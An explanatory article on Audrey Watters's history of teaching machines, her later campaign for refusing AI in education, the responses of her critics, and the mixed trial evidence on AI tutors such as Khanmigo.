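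Skinner next signed with the Rheem Manufacturing Company, now known for water heaters. Their attempt to launch the Didak 101, a machine for teaching spelling, is the climax of his story in Watters's *Teaching Machines* (2021). Skinner's other ideas for the name included "Instructomat" and "Autostructor". He wrote many letters to his contact at Rheem, and the project went badly. Watters told EDUCAUSE that Skinner and Pressey were committed to the science and had specific ideas about how their machines should work, but "the manufacturing companies did not care", because their priority was to make money.

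More recently she told The MIT Press Reader that Skinner could not convince manufacturers his work would be profitable because it came before Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in October 1957 alarmed Americans about their schools. This may explain why his first attempts failed, but he was still trying to sell the idea after Sputnik, when the government and the public were more interested in education.

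Some of Skinner's former colleagues did better. Watters's (2019) list of his network includes Lloyd Homme, who had worked in his Harvard laboratory and co-founded Teaching Machines, Inc., and Ben Wyckoff, the company's chairman. She thinks several of Skinner's students made more money because they worried less about "capital 'S' science". The "Roanoke experiment", the first systematic trial of such technology, also took place in this period. David Kernohan, who reviewed Watters's book for Wonkhe, a British higher education site, doubted the experiment's validity and thought it less of a triumph than people often claim.

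Watters says the first students to use teaching machines thought they were amazing, but thought the opposite after about three weeks. She also largely credits popular culture with turning people against behaviorism. Academics usually say better science replaced it, and cite Noam Chomsky's attacks on Skinner. She adds Stanley Kubrick's film *A Clockwork Orange*, which made conditioning look like a tool of tyranny. The film came out in 1971, the same year as Skinner's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, so it may have damaged his reputation but can hardly explain his troubles with manufacturers a decade earlier.

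### A century of the same promise

Watters argues that personalized learning is about a hundred years old, though its promoters keep presenting it as new. She opens the book with a video in which Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, tells the history of education as though schools had hardly changed since the nineteenth century. "The history is all wrong," she writes. The story of Skinner's classroom visit, which she likened to Thrun's story, credits the invention to one person and a moment of insight, and leaves out Pressey, the tests, the lawyers and IBM. It also has a weak source, since the footnotes to *Teaching Machines* (Watters, 2021) show that Skinner's account of his sudden realization comes from the autobiography he published in 1983, thirty years after the visit.

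Her second claim is that commerce, more than science, decided which machines reached schools. The evidence is good for Pressey and Skinner, who both had working prototypes and a theory but depended on companies that refused, delayed or gave up. Mertala thinks this disproves the usual explanation for the slow pace of change in schools, which blames stubborn teachers. It shows that manufacturers were part of the reason, but not that teachers would have welcomed the machines, since few of them ever had the chance to buy one.

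The third step, from Skinner to the present, is harder to document. Watters sums up her old complaint about Skinner and Papert as "Papert lost, and Skinner won". The book stops before the personal computer, so it mostly leaves readers to notice the resemblance. She tried to supply the missing links by listing Skinner's students and colleagues, who included an inventor of the ankle monitor. But contact with Skinner did not necessarily make someone a follower. The list also includes Shoshana Zuboff, who earned her doctorate at Harvard while Skinner taught there and became a prominent critic of surveillance.

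The Soviet Union and East Germany also built teaching machines, though Watters left them out of the book. She told EDUCAUSE that Soviet students and teachers used the machines more collaboratively, which she takes as a sign that the American wish for an education "about me" shaped the American machines. The Soviet example also suggests that schools can use much the same device in quite different ways, so behaviorist machines may not always produce isolated, obedient students.

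### Michael Horn's objections and other reviews

The most critical review was Horn's *The Quest for an "Automatic Teacher"*. Horn had a stake in the argument, as a co-founder of the Clayton Christensen Institute, named after the theorist of disruption whom Watters had mocked for years. He called the history "solid" and the stories of Pressey and Skinner compelling, but disagreed with the conclusions she drew from them. He argued that Skinner's machine failed because of bad business models and production problems, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could teach, and that even a complete failure in 1960 would not show that today's software limits anyone's freedom. He compared her protest to sitting on top of a moving train and yelling stop.

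He also found the subtitle, *The History of Personalized Learning*, too broad for a book about machines, since tutoring and Montessori schools personalize learning too. He is right, and Watters describes the book more accurately on her website as a "pre-history". He also argued that if behaviorist techniques help Google keep people's attention, then behaviorism works, contrary to what she says about schools. This objection is less convincing, because a technique can get people to click without teaching them algebra, and Horn himself went on to doubt that methods from the consumer internet would transfer to education.

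In a short post, Watters (2021) replied mainly to his tone, saying that he "tone-polices" her work in his first sentence, where he called her snarky. Her better answer is her remark to EDUCAUSE about the industry in general, that companies like to cite studies but proof is not what gets a product adopted. Horn's own evidence fits this fairly well. He cited Khan Academy's more than 100 million users as a contrast with Skinner's failure, then conceded that whether such products successfully personalize learning "is a different question". Still, her answer does not address his main point. The age of a promise is a good reason for a school to ask for evidence before buying, but it doesn't show whether the new product works.

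Watters told EDUCAUSE that she "tried really hard not to make Skinner into the villain," though it would have been easy. Her interviewer thought she had succeeded, and Mertala praised the "humane" way she told the story through him. The excerpts support their view, since she quotes Skinner at length, includes his humor about his pigeons, and takes seriously his concern for bored and struggling children. She is much more critical of behaviorism, which she considers a technology for controlling people.

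Other reviewers were mostly favorable. Joshua Kim wrote in Inside Higher Ed that Watters had given her skepticism "a sturdy historical foundation" (quoted in Watters, 2022). Terry Freedman, in *Teaching Machines* on ICT in Education, found the book highly readable but "not without its faults". A reviewer for the American Association of University Professors approved of the decision to stop before the personal computer, because it showed that the ideas did not depend on any particular hardware. Justin Reich of MIT reviewed the book for the History of Education Society's journal (Reich, 2022). This year, *Review of Teaching machines* (Siddiqua, 2026) called its historical perspective "crucial".

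Behavior analysts, who still work in Skinner's tradition, would take a different approach from Watters or Horn to the question of whether his method taught well. In *Towards a Modern-Day Teaching Machine*, Root and Rehfeldt (2020) argued that programmed instruction has empirical support, and tested it in online courses by measuring quiz scores, discussion posts and instructors' time. The paper came out a year before Watters's book and so does not answer it, but it is closer to the evidence a school would need than any letter to Rheem. The archives can show why a company turned Pressey down, but finding out whether his machine was better than an ordinary lesson requires comparing students who used it with students who did not, and testing them again later, as Pressey had learned to do. Root and Rehfeldt were interested in combining programmed instruction with group learning, and Pressey had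 similarly told Skinner that the machine was only worth having as part of something larger.

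## Second Breakfast and the Case for Refusing AI, 2021–2026

Watters put Hack Education on hold in 2021 and closed it in 2022. She explains on her website that after her son died in 2020, she could not face repeating the criticisms she had been making for years.

She came back with a newsletter, Second Breakfast. She announced it on 11 January 2023 in *Coming soon* (Watters, 2023), although her CV lists that summer as the start. She planned to write about health and fitness technology, the "wellness" business and Silicon Valley's wish to engineer people's bodies and brains. By February 2024 she had returned to ed-tech because she couldn't ignore the stories about AI "revolutionizing" education.

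Watters publishes a free edition every Friday, in which she promises to "snarl" at the week's ed-tech and AI news. Paying subscribers also get a longer essay on Tuesdays. She tells subscribers in *About Second Breakfast* that their support allows her "to refuse AI, to fight techno-fascism". The National Education Policy Center, a research center at the University of Colorado, reposts some editions with her permission and a note that the views are not necessarily its own. Subscriptions probably make her less dependent on conference organizers than she was at Hack Education, but they also mean that part of her income comes from people who signed up to read harsh criticism of ed tech and AI.

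Watters still gives talks, including one at Concordia University on the plagiarism-detection company Turnitin, which she posted on Second Breakfast in autumn 2026. She is also planning another history. In July 2026, Watters wrote in *Who Is Ed-Tech For?* that the title question "gets at the heart" of what she thinks her next book will cover, but she gave no publication date.

### Aristotle for every child

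Her main historical argument is that the promise of AI tutors is an old one. In *I'm Sorry. There's Been a Misunderstanding*, a talk to a consortium of international universities, Watters (2025) quoted Patrick Suppes, a pioneer of computerized teaching. He predicted in 1966 that within a few years millions of schoolchildren would have a personal tutor as well informed as Aristotle. She also discussed Benjamin Bloom's 1984 paper on the "two-sigma problem", which reported that individual tutoring raised results by two standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 98th percentile. Sal Khan cited the paper in a 2023 TED Talk when he promised every student on the planet an AI tutor. Watters points out that nobody has replicated Bloom's result.

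In the May 2026 Second Breakfast post *Broken Record*, Watters traced how "intelligent tutoring systems" became "adaptive learning", then "personalized learning" and now AI tutors. *The Broken Record*, an earlier post with a similar title, is about a Stanford summit on AI and education. John Hennessy, the university's former president, asked the audience whether anyone remembered the MOOC revolution and could say why this time would be different. Hennessy had himself predicted a "tsunami" in education in 2012. Watters put the odds of an AI tutoring revolution at "non-existent", as they had been for MOOCs, computer-assisted instruction and teaching machines.

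That list is less discouraging than she makes it sound. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites encouraging research on computer-assisted programs that adapt to a student's level or give immediate feedback, particularly in mathematics. Some children learned more math from these programs, though the programs never replaced the classroom.

Watters thinks the promises keep coming back because they suit the people who sell and buy ed-tech, who are rarely students or teachers. Her examples include a New York school district that bought a "lifelike" robot teacher from a company that used to sell sex robots, and Claude for Teachers, which Anthropic launched in 2026 for individual teachers. Following the writer Ben Riley, she asked why a company would bypass school districts, which are legally responsible for student data, and leave teachers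 to protect it. This is a practical objection, and at least one district blocked the product. Her own answer is that Anthropic wants public money and classroom data. But the article she links to on the industry's demand for data is about AI companies buying old books, so it doesn't show what Anthropic does with what teachers type.

She makes a broader version of the argument about public schools. In *To Dismantle Democracy, You Subvert Public Schools*, Watters (2026) lists ed-tech with vouchers, charter schools and budget cuts among the means conservatives have used against public education for at least fifty years. She argues that when a school hands companies its infrastructure, curriculum and testing, its staff lose the expertise to run them.

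### "No" as an answer

In autumn 2025 Watters spoke at a technology ethics symposium at Duquesne University. That November, in her newsletter *The Right to Say "No"*, she said she had written about education for more than fifteen years and had never been to a technology event where "No" was a viable response. At most events, she wrote, people admit that a technology does harm and then discuss how to bend it "for good".

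AI refusal is the position that declining to use or adopt AI is a legitimate response to it. Watters thinks it is the right response, mainly for moral and political reasons. In *War Pigs*, published in Second Breakfast in June 2025, she cited OpenAI's pursuit of military contracts, the energy its data centers consume, and the underpaid contract workers who sort violent and sexual material so that companies can train their models. She wrote that even "gold-standard results" showing massive learning gains would not change her mind.

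No classroom trial can refute a position like this, but a teacher might accept every fact on Watters's list and still disagree, concluding that governments should regulate the companies while schools keep using the software. Watters replies that the richest firms in the world build computing for "extraction, exploitation, and domination", and that good intentions in a classroom won't change that purpose.

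The weakest part of her case is the claim that "'AI' and eugenics are inextricable". In *The Right to Say "No"* she supports it by noting that Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender, was drawn to both and was friends with prominent AI researchers. This is guilt by association and has no bearing on what a language model does in a school. She is more persuasive about authoritarian power because she cites actual uses of technology, including a Texas company that helps schools find "problematic" library books and a federal surveillance tool at college football games. But neither depends on students using chatbots, so a school that refused chatbots would leave both in place.

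Watters also argues that refusal is possible. In the October 2026 post where she called "here to stay" speculation, she noted that most technologies do not last. Something else replaces them, though not necessarily something better. Sometimes tastes change or the money runs out, and sometimes people decide together to spend their time and resources elsewhere. She considers this last, political kind of ending the most important to remember.

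### Against doom and against "normal"

On 23 November 2026, Watters (2026) applied this argument to two rival accounts of AI in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a California State University series. She argued that people who warn of human extinction and people who call AI ordinary both tell the public that it has no choice.

Watters's main target was the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* criticized AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised". Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" technologies. It contrasted this view with utopian and dystopian pictures of AI as something like a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Watters asked what had changed between the book and the essay. She did not believe AI had begun to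 work as advertised, and suggested that people had grown used to the fraud. She allowed that this might be a "very ungenerous reading".

It is ungenerous, as a passage she quotes from the book shows. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote there that AI covers a vast array of technologies, some of which work and some of which are snake oil, so they could write both works without changing their minds. In September 2025, they also warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who had accepted their thesis because of a disappointing new model might have misunderstood it, since it does not depend on AI being bad at things.

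Watters agreed with them in rejecting the "doomers", who expect a superintelligence to destroy humanity. Her example was Jacob Coxon, whom she called Joseph, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. She objected that doomers "vastly exaggerate AI's capabilities" and ignore society's ability to respond. In their story, she said, only technology has agency.

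The second objection fits some fatalists but not Coxon, since a public resignation is an attempt to get other people to act. The first is wrong about what AI could already do when she spoke. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that three days earlier, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A system that can do this is not snake oil, so Watters can't reject the forecast that AI will kill people by arguing that the technology is feeble. She could still reject it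 on other grounds, since the proof does not establish that AI will kill anyone.

After discussing the doomers, Watters turned to the view that AI is "normal", the latest in a long line of mundane technologies. She argued that people who hold this view are also telling a story with a fixed direction, in which science and technology always move toward "progress". In response, she drew on *Forces of Production*, David Noble's history of industrial automation in the United States after the Second World War. Noble argued that scientists and engineers pose as independent agents of progress because this wins public support and protects their work from political scrutiny. In his view, they need owners and government agencies to practice their profession at all, so they learn to anticipate what those in power want. If Noble is right, a technology's direction reflects who paid for it, and people with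 different interests might have built something else.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes society by its own logic, and treat the adoption of AI as slow and dependent on institutions. So they do not present AI as inevitable in the way Watters suggests. They also recommend policies to reduce uncertainty and make society resilient to catastrophic risks, which would be pointless if nobody had a choice. A legal scholar who reviewed the essay for Jotwell wrote that its argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs, and expected the word "normal" to cause misinterpretation.

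Watters does have a point about the essay's comparison of AI to electricity and the internet. Almost everyone ended up with both, so a reader who accepts the comparison will tend to ask how fast AI will spread and on what terms. The essay gives much less attention to whether a school or a town might decline AI altogether, which is the choice Watters cares about. The essay also has critics on the opposite side. The post *ai is not normal technology*, on the forum LessWrong, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true.

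### Khanmigo, the "non-event"

Watters's claims about schools are better supported. In July 2026 she wrote that AI had found no "killer app, in education or anywhere", apart from plagiarism and cheating on homework. "Anywhere" is hard to defend, given that Contractor and Reyes put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. On education, though, her strongest support comes from Khan. Three years after launching Khanmigo, an AI tutor for Khan Academy, he told the education news site Chalkbeat that "for a lot of students, it was a non-event". In the Star-Telegram's syndicated copy of the article, *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, Khan compares the chatbot to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to ask for help, which most won't do. Meyer's *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors* quotes Khan's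 colleague Kristen DiCerbo, who said she was not yet seeing "the revolution in education". Khan still considers AI "part of the solution", a remark that *Lessons from Khanmigo* (2026) quotes from the Chalkbeat interview.

Watters (2026), in *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too*, replied the next day with "very vocal guffaws". When an ed-tech revolution fails, she wrote, people usually blame the teachers for using the product wrongly, then the students, and then the company builds the product into everything so that nobody can avoid it. Khan Academy did put Khanmigo into its practice problems because too few students were seeking it out. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* describes the redesign as an ordinary improvement that gives the tutor information about what a student has mastered and lets it offer a review of earlier skills. Both descriptions are accurate, since students have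 less choice about the new version and it may also teach better.

Watters added that no research had found that asking a chatbot the right kind of question leads to better learning. At least one study suggests otherwise: in their November 2026 review for Stanford, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe an experiment with 179 undergraduates, mostly engineers, in which those more skilled at prompting a chatbot and checking its output learned more from it. This is a correlation among university students, so it does little to justify using a tutor that twelve-year-olds ignore.

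The vendors have offered little evidence to prove her wrong. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), a brief from an organization that reviews school curricula, examined the public claims of ten companies, four of them among the largest publishers. Only one cited third-party evidence that its AI tool improved student outcomes. Some advertised their AI features by citing studies of older products that had no AI. EdReports did not test any of the tools, so the brief leaves open whether they work.

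### What the trials found

The largest trial of an AI tutor in American public schools tested Khanmigo. Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low followed 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two school years. They randomly assigned grades within each school to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial math sessions. *One Click Away*, their paper on the trial, reports that these students climbed 1.3 percentile ranks a term on a national scale, a gain of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, which is far below Bloom's two.

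Even this gain may not come from the AI, because it resembles what other studies found for Khan Academy practice without it. Oreopoulos and Low found that 96 percent of students tried Khanmigo, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for any "keen, engaged student" who wanted it. Other products have the same problem. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which students were supposed to use an AI tutoring program for an hour a week but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another.

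A second experiment in the same county tested the effect of the AI separately from that of the practice software. For *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave more than 6,000 students math exercises with or without an AI tutor and tested them a week later. The students with AI worked more slowly, attempted fewer questions and, overall, remembered no more than those without it. They showed a small, statistically marginal gain on practiced material only when they also had to get three answers right in a row before moving on.

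Trials in other countries are more favorable to AI. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used Gemini in half of their math lessons for eight weeks, and their students gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The margin of error is wide, from almost no gain to nearly half a standard deviation. Students who were already strong gained the most. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance and paid an outside firm to write and give the tests. In the Gemini lessons, teachers planned the lesson, set the starting prompts, put students in pairs and led a discussion afterward. The other classrooms had ordinary lessons without this format or the shared devices, so the trial can't show how much of the gain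 came from the AI.

Adults were closely involved in a British trial too. In Google and Eedi's *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 secondary students received math help by online chat from human tutors, an AI, or prewritten hints. A team of 17 human tutors supervised every message the AI sent. Walker and colleagues summarize the AI tutoring as at least equal to human tutoring, with better performance on new topics. The result is promising for a small trial, but a school hoping to save money on tutors would still have to employ them.

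In much of the best evidence, whether AI helps or harms learning depends on how students use it. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject and write an essay, and allowed about half of them to use AI. On tests taken without AI, those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the rest immediately afterward and 0.21 higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who had asked AI to explain things and faded for those who had it write the essay, though students chose how to use it. In an earlier experiment with about 1,000 Turkish high school students, which Walker and colleagues also cover, unrestricted access to a chatbot improved practice grades but then led to a 17 percent drop on an exam taken without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided this drop.

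Watters wrote in *War Pigs* that abundant evidence shows AI is an "anti-education technology". The Turkish exam is evidence for that, and the Sierra Leone and undergraduate trials are evidence against it. Walker and colleagues found 52 rigorous studies in all. The results were mixed, few of the studies came from American schools, and none showed whether gains last over the long term. Watters also dismissed AI's benefits to busy people as "anecdotes". For teachers, at least, there is stronger evidence of a modest benefit. Walker and colleagues describe a controlled trial with 259 science teachers in England, in which those who had ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent an average of 25 minutes a week less on lesson preparation than those who worked without AI, with no detectable loss of quality.

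### Bans and their critics

In 2026 New York City and Los Angeles, the country's two largest school districts, paused AI in their classrooms, as EdSurge's *Does an AI Pause Protect Students, or Leave Some Behind?* (2026) reported in October. The pauses strongly support Watters's claim that institutions can refuse AI. Students are less certain to comply. In a survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, more than half of the teenagers whose school had blocked an AI tool switched to using it on a personal device.

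In *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, Jaime Casap, who used to promote education technology at Google, argues that blanket bans will hurt children who need help most. He defends New Mexico's use of Amira, software that listens to children read aloud and screens them for reading problems. The state has been under a court order since 2018 to do better by its most underserved students. The example is good because a reading screener has little in common with a chatbot that writes essays, and a broad ban could remove both. But he weakens his case by comparing the backlash to parents' refusal of the measles vaccine. Decades of research support the vaccine, while nine of the ten companies in the EdReports brief cited no independent evidence that their AI improved student outcomes.

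Yvette Renteria of Common Sense Media supports the pause for now because her team has yet to find an AI tool that is valuable for children's learning. In the meantime, she wants schools to teach students to use AI responsibly. Watters has said that a good enough trial would not change her mind, though it could presumably change Renteria's.
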